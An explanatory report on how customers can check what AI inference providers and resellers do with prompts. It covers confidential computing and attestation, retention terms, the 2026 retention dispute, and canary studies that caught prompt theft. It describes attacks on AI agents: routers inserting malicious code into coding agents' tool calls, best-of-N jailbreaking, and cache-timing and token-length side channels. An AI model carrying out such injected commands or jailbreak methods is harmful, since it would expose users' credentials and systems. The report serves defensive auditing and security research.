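# How customers and auditors can verify what an AI provider does with their inputs

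## The path of a prompt and the kinds of evidence about it

Most people and companies that use large language models send their prompts over the internet to a provider, a company that runs the model, and get back a response and a bill. Everything in between happens on computers that the customer cannot inspect. Providers promise that staff do not read the prompt, that nobody keeps a copy, and that the advertised model wrote the answer. Customers mostly take these promises on trust.

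Researchers and companies are now trying to supply evidence instead. Security researchers plant traceable secrets in prompts and watch for their use. Chip makers sell processors that can sign a statement about the software they are running. Statisticians compare a provider's answers with those of the model it advertises, and cryptographers write proofs that a computation ran as described. In *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), HD Moore reported that his team at the security company Dragos had put fake secrets into two million prompts and found three breached providers. The team also found cases where companies had ignored zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request, subject to stated exceptions.

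A customer or auditor may want evidence on three questions:

- Who can read the input, and who can keep it?
- Which model produced the answer?
- Did the provider keep its other commitments, for example to run a safety check on the model or to filter certain requests?

The answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. For example, a provider could block its own staff from accessing any prompt and still answer with a smaller or compressed model, a practice known as model substitution. A provider could also serve the right model but store everything.

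### From the application to the GPU and back

When a company's application uses a hosted model to answer questions, it first assembles a prompt. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, lists what goes into the prompt: the developer's instructions, the user's words, retrieved documents, stored memory and the output of other tools. So the prompt often contains much more than the user typed. The company decides who sees it until it leaves the company's own systems.

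Many applications then call a reseller (also called a router or gateway), which passes requests to several providers through a single interface. TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, encrypts each leg separately, so the reseller decrypts the request, reads it as plain text and encrypts it again for the next company. It can change both the request and the response. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a blog post about an academic study of such routers, repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a seller on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The seller pools access keys from a larger aggregator, which goes through the reseller OpenRouter, which sends the request to the company hosting the model. All four companies hold the full text, although the developer chose only the seller.

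Some intermediaries abuse this position. That study tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones, according to VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data*. Nine of them inserted malicious code into tool calls, the structured instructions a model uses to get other software to act. This shows that a company in the middle can rewrite an answer. Seventeen of the free routers touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait. The sample came from online storefronts and public communities, so these counts are a poor guide to how established resellers behave.

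The customer may not know the route a prompt takes. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos traced about two thousand routes and could not identify at least one system on several hundred of them. One router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic to an open marketplace, where individual sellers had switched on request logging and were collecting the requests. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped. Resellers may not know the full route either. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it was examining network paths for signs that requests were going on to third parties.

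The request arrives at the provider's gateway, which checks the customer's key, enforces limits and content rules, and counts tokens for the bill. Anyone who controls the gateway can copy the prompt before it reaches a model. This may have happened in the largest breach that Dragos found. Some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos inferred from this that the attacker was copying traffic at the gateway, but nobody has confirmed this. KBY Technologies points out that if Dragos is right, a retention setting applied after the gateway could not have protected those requests.

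A provider's security tools can also read prompts. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the AI company MiniMax disclosed that its monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including some marked for zero data retention (ZDR), stored the addresses in security logs and automatically visited some of them.

The gateway passes the prompt to the serving software, which processes requests from many customers together and caches intermediate results to reuse when another prompt begins the same way. The provider's engineers can log or alter anything at this stage, and a provider would also swap the model here. Other customers may be able to learn a little about a prompt too, because a request that shares its opening with a cached one gets a faster reply, so they can test guesses about someone else's prompt by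 timing the replies. Zhou and colleagues cite a late-2024 audit of 17 commercial providers that detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across users.

The provider may rent the machine from a cloud operator, which then runs the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor can access the memory that holds the prompt. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains that the operator's staff can also use administrative controls to duplicate or reconfigure a machine. The prompt then travels over a connection from the main processor to the GPU, the separate chip that does most of the model's arithmetic. Memory dumps, performance counters and other debugging features on the GPU can also expose the prompt.

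The response travels the same path in reverse, and every party that could read the prompt can read or change the response. According to VPNCentral, no major provider cryptographically binds a response to the model that produced it, so the customer cannot tell whether the text arrived as the model wrote it. Someone who can only watch the encrypted traffic can still learn about the response, because many services send it one token at a time and the size of each encrypted packet reveals the length of the token inside. Zhou and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on those lengths, reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' responses and inferred the topic of 55%.

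### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption in transit protects data on the network, and encryption at rest protects data on a disk, but neither protects data in use. To produce an answer, the machine turns the prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. It needs the actual values to do this. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that they were not ready for the scale and speed that AI services require. The prompt therefore has to exist in readable form somewhere on the provider's side, and the practical question is who can access it there.

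Confidential computing uses hardware to try to narrow that group. It relies on the trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the hardware isolates so that the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what runs inside. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The hardware also switches off the debugging features that would let an outsider watch the program run.

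A TEE can enclose a single program or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the two main technologies for the larger kind. Enclosing a whole machine is convenient, but it puts an entire operating system, including any flaws, inside the protected area. The GPU needs its own protection. On GPUs that support this, such as Nvidia's H100, software in the processor's TEE decrypts the prompt, encrypts it again and sends it to a second TEE on the GPU.

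A remote customer can rely on isolation only if they can check that the provider has turned it on. To allow this check, the machine measures its startup code, its operating system and the programs it loads. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a piece of software or its settings that changes if the software changes. The machine puts these measurements into an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software it is running. The signature traces back to a hardware root of trust, a key anchored in the chip that the operator should not be able to extract. The customer's software checks the signature and compares each measurement with a reference value, the fingerprint it expects for the approved software.

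The attestation can also carry a public encryption key whose private half exists only inside the TEE. If the customer encrypts the prompt with that key, the parties that relay it can't read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a design in which the company running the service decrypts the prompt and forwards it to the TEE. A provider with that design could truthfully advertise that its model runs in a TEE while its gateway reads every prompt. A valid measurement also doesn't show that a program behaves well, because a program that logs all its input can have one too.

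### When the party under examination owns the machine

In most computer security, a machine's owner is the defender and the attacker is an outsider, but here the customer wants to check the owner. The operator of an ordinary server could have edited any log, dashboard or status report it produces, so attestation relies on a key that the operator does not hold. In the threat model of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper, the attacker therefore has complete control of every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE. The attacker could be a dishonest provider, but an intruder who has taken over the provider's servers has the same powers, and a single employee might too.

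The operator can also physically access the hardware, so the protection is not absolute. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose definitions the paper adopts, aims to make reading a TEE's contents too difficult to be "an economically or logically viable attack", rather than impossible.

Another problem is that the strongest checks on a provider require its consent. Zhou and colleagues examined ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider, and a customer could not adopt any of them alone. Researchers have also done little work on providers as possible wrongdoers. A provider or intermediary was the adversary in 20 of the 50 defenses in the survey, but in only 6 of the 70 studies that carried out attacks or measurements.

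### Five kinds of evidence, ranked by trust

The table runs from the evidence that leans hardest on the provider's word to the evidence that leans on it least.

| Evidence | What the customer has to trust | Does it need the provider's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The provider's honesty and its ability to do what it promised | Yes |
| Auditor's report | The auditor's skill and independence, and that little has changed since the audit | Yes |
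| Test from outside | The test's design, and the provider's word on whatever the test cannot catch | No |
| Hardware attestation | The chip maker, the safety of its keys, and whoever reviewed the software | Yes |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the software that checks the proof | Yes |

A contract can cover matters that no instrument can measure, and it gives the customer a remedy, but it cannot make a provider aware of an intruder. Constantin (2026) writes in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that none of the three breached providers knew of the theft until Dragos told them, so even a sincere assurance from them would have been wrong. A contract also binds only the company that made the promise, which is a problem when a prompt passes through four companies.

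An auditor can inspect parts of a provider's system that customers cannot. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators have no access to customers' data, and it put that guarantee into its service terms. The security firm NCC Group then reviewed the claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite the case because such controls are hard for outsiders to verify. Even with an audit, the customer still relies on a description of the system as it was at the time of the review.

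Anyone can run outside tests without permission, and a positive result can be very strong evidence. If a secret existed in only one prompt and someone uses it, someone has read that prompt. A negative result is much weaker evidence, because the test can't detect someone who copies prompts but never uses the planted secret. Tests are therefore in the middle of the table, even though they don't require trusting a chip maker.

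Attestation moves most of the trust from the provider to the hardware manufacturer, and it slows queries only slightly. Zhou and colleagues report that the protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper GPUs adds less than 7% overhead for most language-model queries.

Cryptographic methods require the least trust and by far the most computation. Secure multi-party computation protects the prompt by splitting the work among several computers so that none of them sees it. The first such system to run a model with 7 billion parameters needed about five minutes for each token. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. It can help verify which model ran, but the provider producing the proof may still see the prompt. The survey's example, zkLLM, handles models of up to 13 billion parameters and takes just under 15 minutes per proof.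 Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of 2025 at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, so neither method is close to practical for an ordinary request to a leading commercial model.

Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU AI Act and the main American risk-management framework, and found that none requires providers to let customers verify which model handled a request or how many tokens it used. If a provider offers neither attestation nor proofs, customers can rely only on outside tests, any audit the provider has commissioned, and the exact wording of the provider's promises.

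## Stating exactly what the provider has promised

A provider that says "we do not keep your data" could mean several things. It might never write prompts to disk, delete them after a month, or store them but stop its staff from reading them. Each promise needs different evidence, so a customer has to find out which ones the provider has made before testing any of them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, distinguishes the promise "we won't train on your data" from "we don't have your data."

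The terms OpenAI and Anthropic published in autumn 2026 show that such a promise can have many parts. OpenAI's data terms apply to its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. A business needs OpenAI's approval to turn on zero data retention (ZDR) there. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets rules for the models the company considers risky enough to need extra safeguards. In November 2026 these were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Fable, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos, which only approved partners can use.

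| Part of the promise | OpenAI's API with ZDR | Anthropic's covered models, default business terms |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | No prompts or responses in abuse-monitoring logs, but some features still store them | Anthropic or the cloud platform stores both |
| Duration | Nothing beyond short-lived caches on eligible features | At least 30 days |
| Human review | None, except for suspected child abuse images | Approved reviewers only, for example after software flags something |
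| Use in training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with the customer's explicit permission |
| Automated scanning | Yes | Yes |
| Subcontractors | A network company helps decrypt traffic, and outside tools follow their own policies | The 30-day rule also applies on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms |
| Legal exceptions | OpenAI must report apparent child abuse material | Anthropic keeps data longer if the law requires it |

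### What the terms allow

OpenAI can store API data in abuse-monitoring logs and as application state. The logs hold prompts and responses for up to 30 days by default. Application state is the data that some features need to work, such as an uploaded file or a saved conversation. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps a customer's content out of the logs, but it prevents the storage of application state only for features that OpenAI lists as eligible. File uploads, batch jobs, fine-tuning and saved conversations are not eligible, so a company with ZDR switched on could still have files stored at OpenAI until somebody deletes them. Even eligible features can leave encrypted intermediate results on GPU machines for up to 24 hours. To find out what OpenAI holds, an auditor needs the account's settings and a list of the features that the company's software uses.

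The two companies' 30-day periods also differ. OpenAI keeps logs for at most 30 days, although it can keep them longer if the law requires it or if doing so is "reasonably necessary" to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic keeps data for at least 30 days, then deletes it automatically unless a safety investigation or a legal duty prevents this. According to DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years.

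Anthropic's promise about human review is fairly specific. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no Anthropic staff can read stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when automated systems flag possible harm, and a log that the reviewers cannot edit records each access. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access. An auditor could check much of this, whereas a general assurance of privacy would be hard to check. But customers still depend on Anthropic to send every access through that process.

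OpenAI promises ZDR customers that its staff will not review their content, except for images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models, with advance written notice. Under one version of this, which OpenAI calls Safety Retention, it can store the requests that its classifiers flag and have people read them, if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

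Software still reads prompts under ZDR, because both companies scan traffic for misuse as it arrives. The scans produce data such as a classifier's verdict on a prompt, which OpenAI's terms describe as metadata derived from customer content. ZDR keeps the content out of the abuse logs, but a customer who also wants the verdicts deleted should ask about them separately. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that both companies collect metadata from business customers, and that it is hard to find out exactly what the metadata contains. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises buyers to ask about logs, metadata, telemetry and safety signals as well as prompts and responses.

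Other companies may handle the data too. For requests to its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt web traffic within the chosen region. If a request uses an outside tool, the tool's owner applies its own retention policy. Anthropic writes that stored prompts to its models stay with Amazon for customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, with Google for customers of Google's Agent Platform, and with Anthropic for customers who buy from it directly. The same 30-day rule applies in each case, but an auditor would have to examine a different company's systems.

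### The 2026 dispute over retention

Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect on June 9, 2026, when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Individual subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected businesses with ZDR, some of which had it written into their contracts. They could keep ZDR with older models but had to turn on retention to use the new ones.

Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. A system that checks each request and then discards it could miss the pattern. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves had stolen some customers' credentials, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.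 Anthropic denies that it wanted the data for training.

Some customers refused the new terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on questions it keeps private, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because this would have exposed the questions, DeepLearning.AI reports. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models, according to Willing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic had predicted that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

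OpenAI instead promised on August 19, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), to keep offering ZDR to eligible API customers as its models became more capable. It agreed with Anthropic that some risks only show up across several interactions, and it previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system meant to find them without letting staff see the content. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers. Because OpenAI has the right to withdraw ZDR from individual customers, the promise is better read as a general policy than as a guarantee to any one business.

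By early September Anthropic had partly reversed course. It announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets businesses keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and it offered eligible customers ZDR on Fable until that system was ready. The ZDR offer covers a customer's internal business applications, and Anthropic can change or withdraw it.

This did not satisfy everyone. On September 14, Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026) described restrictions at three large companies:

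- Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and relied on its own Nemotron models for internal work.
- Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work.
- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for irrevocable ZDR guarantees before it would offer the models through its own products.

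These details come from a single news report that relied on unnamed sources, and none of the companies immediately answered Reuters' questions. Palantir's reported demand for the word "irrevocable" makes sense given the published terms, because the provider can withdraw ZDR even after a customer has built a product around it. The restrictions are evidence of how much these companies feared misuse of their data, but Reuters describes no case in which Anthropic had misused it.

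### Codex and the Navier–Stokes proof

OpenAI's own dispute that month was about training. On September 8 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had found the proof. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on closely related problems using several AI tools, including OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Their project had lasted almost a year, according to Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

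Buckmaster wrote that he and Alpöge had put all their drafts into Codex. He asked OpenAI whether the new model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes him as saying he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

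OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) states that neither the company's researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that they had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. But OpenAI could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, although it thought this unlikely. De-identifying data removes what links it to a person, but a draft proof without its author's name still contains the mathematics. The admission therefore matters to anyone who uses such tools for unpublished research.

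A day later OpenAI went further and told the New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training. Willison dates the pair's breakthrough to August 15, so this denial covers the most important weeks. It does not cover the earlier months of the project or anyone else's prompts. OpenAI also points out that the two teams' proofs differ significantly, and that the teams proved different results about the Euler equations, a related problem without viscosity. These differences are some evidence against copying. They are weaker evidence that the drafts did not make the model slightly better at this kind of mathematics, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

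A provider's promise can depend on the type of account. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but does not train on content from business products or the API by default. Two researchers could therefore enter the same draft into Codex under different promises about training. Customers should also ask about access and training separately, because OpenAI could truthfully answer that the model had not looked up anyone's data without disclosing what it had been trained on.

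### A court order that stopped deletion

A provider may also be unable to keep a promise it made in good faith. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would normally have deleted. DeepLearning.AI reports that the order even covered conversations users had erased themselves. OpenAI's chief executive publicly criticized the newspaper's lawyers for demanding that the company retain private user data and argued that this violated users' expectations (Gülen, 2025, *Sam Altman confronts NYT lawsuit head-on*).

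OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers, because it had never had their data. This is a practical reason to prefer a promise not to store prompts over a promise to delete them later. Until deletion, the provider holds a copy that a court can demand or an intruder can steal. DeepLearning.AI notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has addressed whether a court could also reach monitoring logs that a customer keeps on its own servers in a suit against the AI company.

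### What contracts and security audits examine

A contract can turn parts of a published policy into obligations. OpenAI offers businesses a data processing addendum, which sets out how it handles personal data, and Anthropic's agreements with organizations provide for notice of breaches. If a contract requires OpenAI to warn a customer before withdrawing ZDR, the customer has time to stop sending sensitive material. But Anthropic's June rule showed that a ZDR contract may not extend to the next model, so customers should check which models and features their agreement covers and how the provider can change those terms.

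Providers also point to outside audits. OpenAI tells businesses that independent auditors validate its testing and monitoring. A common audit for cloud software companies is SOC 2, which follows a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. An accounting firm examines the company's controls, the procedures and technical settings meant to keep data safe. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can add other categories such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

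For a retention promise, a Type 2 report that includes confidentiality could be quite informative. The auditor might check deletion settings, the list of staff with access to stored prompts, and a sample of the approvals for that access. But the auditor works from samples and the company's own description of its system, and does not follow each prompt from the gateway to the GPU. The report can leave out subcontractors' controls and, like any audit, covers only the past.

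Customers should also check that the audit covers the system they use. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their new monitoring systems, neither published an independent audit of the design, according to DeepLearning.AI. Even a recent report with the right scope could miss an intruder who was copying prompts throughout the audit, if the provider had not noticed the theft and the auditor's samples did not reveal it.

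## Planting traceable secrets to detect leaks

Moore's team at Dragos found the three breached providers by planting canaries (unique fake secrets) in about two million prompts that it sent to widely used AI services between July and November 2026.

### How a canary leads back to one request

The tester creates a unique secret, puts it in a single request, and records the request's time, model, reseller, and privacy settings. If someone uses the secret weeks later, the tester can look up the exact request it came from. The leak must have happened between the time the request was sent and the time the secret was used.

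According to iMagazine's *Badacz wysłał 2 miliony pułapek w promptach AI* (2026), Moore planted access keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, passwords for logging in to remote servers, unique web addresses, and links to private code repositories. The AWS keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts where Amazon's logs recorded everything a visitor tried. The web addresses led to servers that the team controlled, which recorded the time and network address of each visit.

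A login with a planted password is better evidence of wrongdoing than a visit to a planted web address. Software opens web addresses for many ordinary reasons, such as scanning them for malware or fetching a page the user asked about. It is much harder to think of an innocent reason to log in to a server with a password from a stranger's prompt.

A canary identifies the request, but several companies may have handled it. To narrow down the source, the tester can compare requests that took different routes, or send some to a single provider. Dragos also mapped the routes. KBY Technologies describes how the team put an image's address in its requests to detect any system that fetched the image. The team also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router passes back the error message from the next one, which exposes the chain.

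The other possible source of a leak is the tester, who has a copy of every secret. This seems unlikely to explain Dragos's main findings, because the stolen keys clustered by provider and by time.

### Three breached providers

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July. The largest involved a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos sent to one provider, one per request, during a few short windows in late October. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the attacker stole every request sent in those windows.

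The attacker tried some of the keys within hours. Amazon's logs recorded searches for stored files and more credentials, and attempts to create new users, which would have let the attacker keep access. In total, the attacker made tens of thousands of calls to AWS. On November 1, the attacker also began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing computer defenses, but only to check that the keys still worked.

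Dragos went beyond these records in inferring that the attacker was copying traffic at the gateway and that one attacker had probably broken into two of the providers. Someone had used secrets sent to one provider together with secrets sent to the other, from a single rented server. A dishonest employee is a less likely explanation, since an employee of one provider would not normally see the other's traffic. But a break-in at a supplier that both providers used might produce the same pattern.

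Dragos also thinks the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts, because the providers processed those prompts alongside the bait. This seems right for the largest breach, where the attacker took every test request and so was probably not picking out particular ones.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention (ZDR). The providers may still have kept their promise, because an intruder who copies traffic as it arrives can take a prompt that the provider never stores. As Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." Dragos has not named the three companies, so outsiders can't compare its account with theirs.

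### Resellers that logged prompts

Other leaks did not require a break-in. The open marketplace where Dragos caught sellers logging requests sends each request to the seller with the lowest price, and the sellers who collected prompts had undercut the others. Dragos does not name the marketplace.

The people using these secrets seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, on a Mac in France, took the passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them, then tested several of the AWS keys from the same machine. The login attempts are direct evidence of misuse. Dragos has less direct evidence that sellers set low prices to attract prompts, although that motive would explain the prices.

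A customer who avoided the marketplace could still have been exposed. The Hacker News reports that one of the keys tested in France had gone through the router that was quietly forwarding traffic to the marketplace. By tracing routes, Dragos also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

### MiniMax and the opened links

Dragos's post also described a Chinese AI lab without naming it. OpenRouter identified the models as MiniMax's. *MiniMax data exposure warning* (The News International, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that Dragos named the company too.

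The lab's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models between July and October. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), the share was about two-thirds. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that the visits came 40 to 130 hours after the model had answered. Somebody must have kept at least the links for that long.

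The same thing happened when Dragos sent prompts to US companies that host the lab's models. Dragos inferred that the prompts were flowing back to the lab, so choosing a US host may not have kept a customer's data in the country. Later, software running on another company's cloud tried to copy the private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only for prompts sent to that lab's models. This is further evidence that the source was the lab and not the hosts.

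In one case, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. The incident shows that someone had the complete link, but it could have come from a log containing only links, which MiniMax says it had.

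In a notice on November 24, MiniMax blamed the security monitoring system that extracted and opened links. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, the company said it had recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, had switched the system off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed, and had deleted the stored web addresses. It also said that, apart from the opened links, it had found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

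This could account for most of the automated visits, but it fits less well with the attempts to copy private repositories, which go further than opening a link. Even if MiniMax is right about everything, it kept part of the content of requests marked ZDR. Deleting the stored addresses was probably good for customers, but it also removed records that an outside investigator could have used to check the company's account.

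Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious. It told anyone who had used MiniMax M3, M2.7 or M3.1 Flash on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed, and to revoke any keys and passwords among them. The advice is sensible while the facts are in dispute, because replacing a key is usually much less trouble than having someone misuse it.

Dragos also saw one large US provider keep visiting a secret link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has good reason to open a link once, but the later visits suggest that the provider had saved the address.

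### OpenRouter's response

On November 22, three days after Dragos published its findings, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers from its platform. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). OpenRouter said it had notified all customers who might be affected and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

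The figure of 125 includes providers that the researchers had flagged and other endpoints that OpenRouter removed as a precaution, so it is not a count of proven leaks. By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it dropped. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that Dragos judged to be breached.

OpenRouter links to notices from several providers. Novita's notice covers requests to MiniMax models, and Together's covers prompts that leaked from requests in June and July. Phala, which runs models inside TEEs, published a preliminary incident report. Some affected providers have posted nothing. Whether a company appears on OpenRouter's list does not establish whether it is one of Dragos's three.

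OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers. It will also require "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring an endpoint's ZDR status, though it does not specify in the announcement what would count. ZDR on OpenRouter is partly a routing rule that lets customers send requests only to endpoints with that status, so it depends on OpenRouter's list being accurate. Customers also need to choose the right setting, because opting out of training does not exclude providers that store prompts.

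### The study of 428 resellers

Earlier in 2026, Hanzhi Liu and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara used canaries to test resellers in *Your Agent Is Mine*, their study of 28 paid and 400 free routers. They bought access to the paid routers through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify shops. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and forums.

In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, researchers opened an account with each reseller and connected a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, inside an isolated test environment. The agent worked on realistic programming tasks and carried out every command the reseller returned, while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections and file changes. They also let AWS keys and a key to an Ethereum cryptocurrency wallet pass through the resellers. They counted an AWS key as used only if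 they could attribute later AWS activity to it.

| What the researchers observed | Paid resellers (28) | Free resellers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Someone emptied the planted Ethereum wallet | 0 | 1 |
| The reseller inserted malicious code into a command | 1 | 8 |

The wallet held less than $50. The zeros for paid resellers are only weak evidence that paying makes a customer safer, because 28 is a small sample and one paid reseller inserted malicious code. The study also left out enterprise and invitation-only services.

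This study improves on Dragos's individual cases by giving counts from a known sample. But in both studies, when someone uses a key that passed through a reseller, the thief may work for a company further along the route. The customer has still lost the secret, but could be wrong to blame the reseller they chose.

The researchers also reversed the experiment by acting as the intermediary. They set up poorly secured relay servers as decoys, and other people's traffic began to flow through them. The decoys handled about two billion tokens and exposed 99 different credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The people in those sessions could not see that their prompts were passing through the researchers' machines. The exposed credentials suggest that ordinary prompts contain plenty of secrets worth stealing, and that the bait in these studies was realistic.

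In another experiment, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators used. Strangers then used it to process 100 million tokens. The researchers could not always tell from the logs whether a router operator or someone further down a chain of resellers was using the key.

### When no canary goes off

If someone uses a canary, that can cast serious doubt on a provider's ZDR promise, but canaries cannot confirm that the provider kept it. If a customer sends a thousand canaries and nobody ever uses one, the provider may have deleted every prompt, or it may have stored them all on a disk that nobody has opened.

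Canaries can also miss quiet copying. A reseller can save every prompt for its commercial value and ignore the passwords in it, and an employee can read a confidential business plan without clicking on any links. *Your Agent Is Mine* says that "clients cannot observe router-side retention". A provider that trained a model on the prompts might not set off a canary either. Canaries are best at catching thieves who want cloud accounts, but many businesses worry mainly about these other uses of their data.

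Seeing no activity also means little if the tester stops watching too early. Someone tried keys from the October breach within hours, but the Feishu link appeared after 24 days and the US provider was still visiting its link after two months. A one-week trial would have missed the last two. Even a long trial covers only the routes and dates on which the tester sent prompts, and the provider could suffer a breach afterwards.

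When a canary is triggered, the tester still has to work out why. An intruder, a dishonest employee and a reseller that logs prompts on purpose could all try the same AWS key, and Amazon's log entry might look the same in each case. Dragos had to rely on other clues, such as rejected requests among the stolen ones, or two providers' secrets on one server. A customer with only a few canaries will often learn that a prompt leaked but not who was responsible.

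Dragos recommends that developers plant canaries in their own traffic and treat any use of one as a security incident. An advantage over relying on someone else's study is that the canaries follow the same routes as the developers' real prompts. Dragos also advises customers to choose the upstream providers themselves and to check that privacy settings actually change where requests go.

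## Checking a hardware attestation before sending data

Attestation lets the customer's software check the provider's machine before sending it a prompt, whereas a canary can reveal a leak only after someone has read the prompt. The software sends the machine a random number, receives signed evidence, and runs a series of checks on that evidence. It encrypts and sends the prompt only if every check passes.

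### The checks in order

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the procedure for AMD's confidential virtual machines. Intel's hardware uses different names and firmware interfaces, but the structure is much the same.

The customer's software first generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and sends it to the machine, which has to include it in the evidence. Without the nonce, the operator could record evidence while the machine was running approved software, then install different software and keep sending the recording, which would still have a valid signature.

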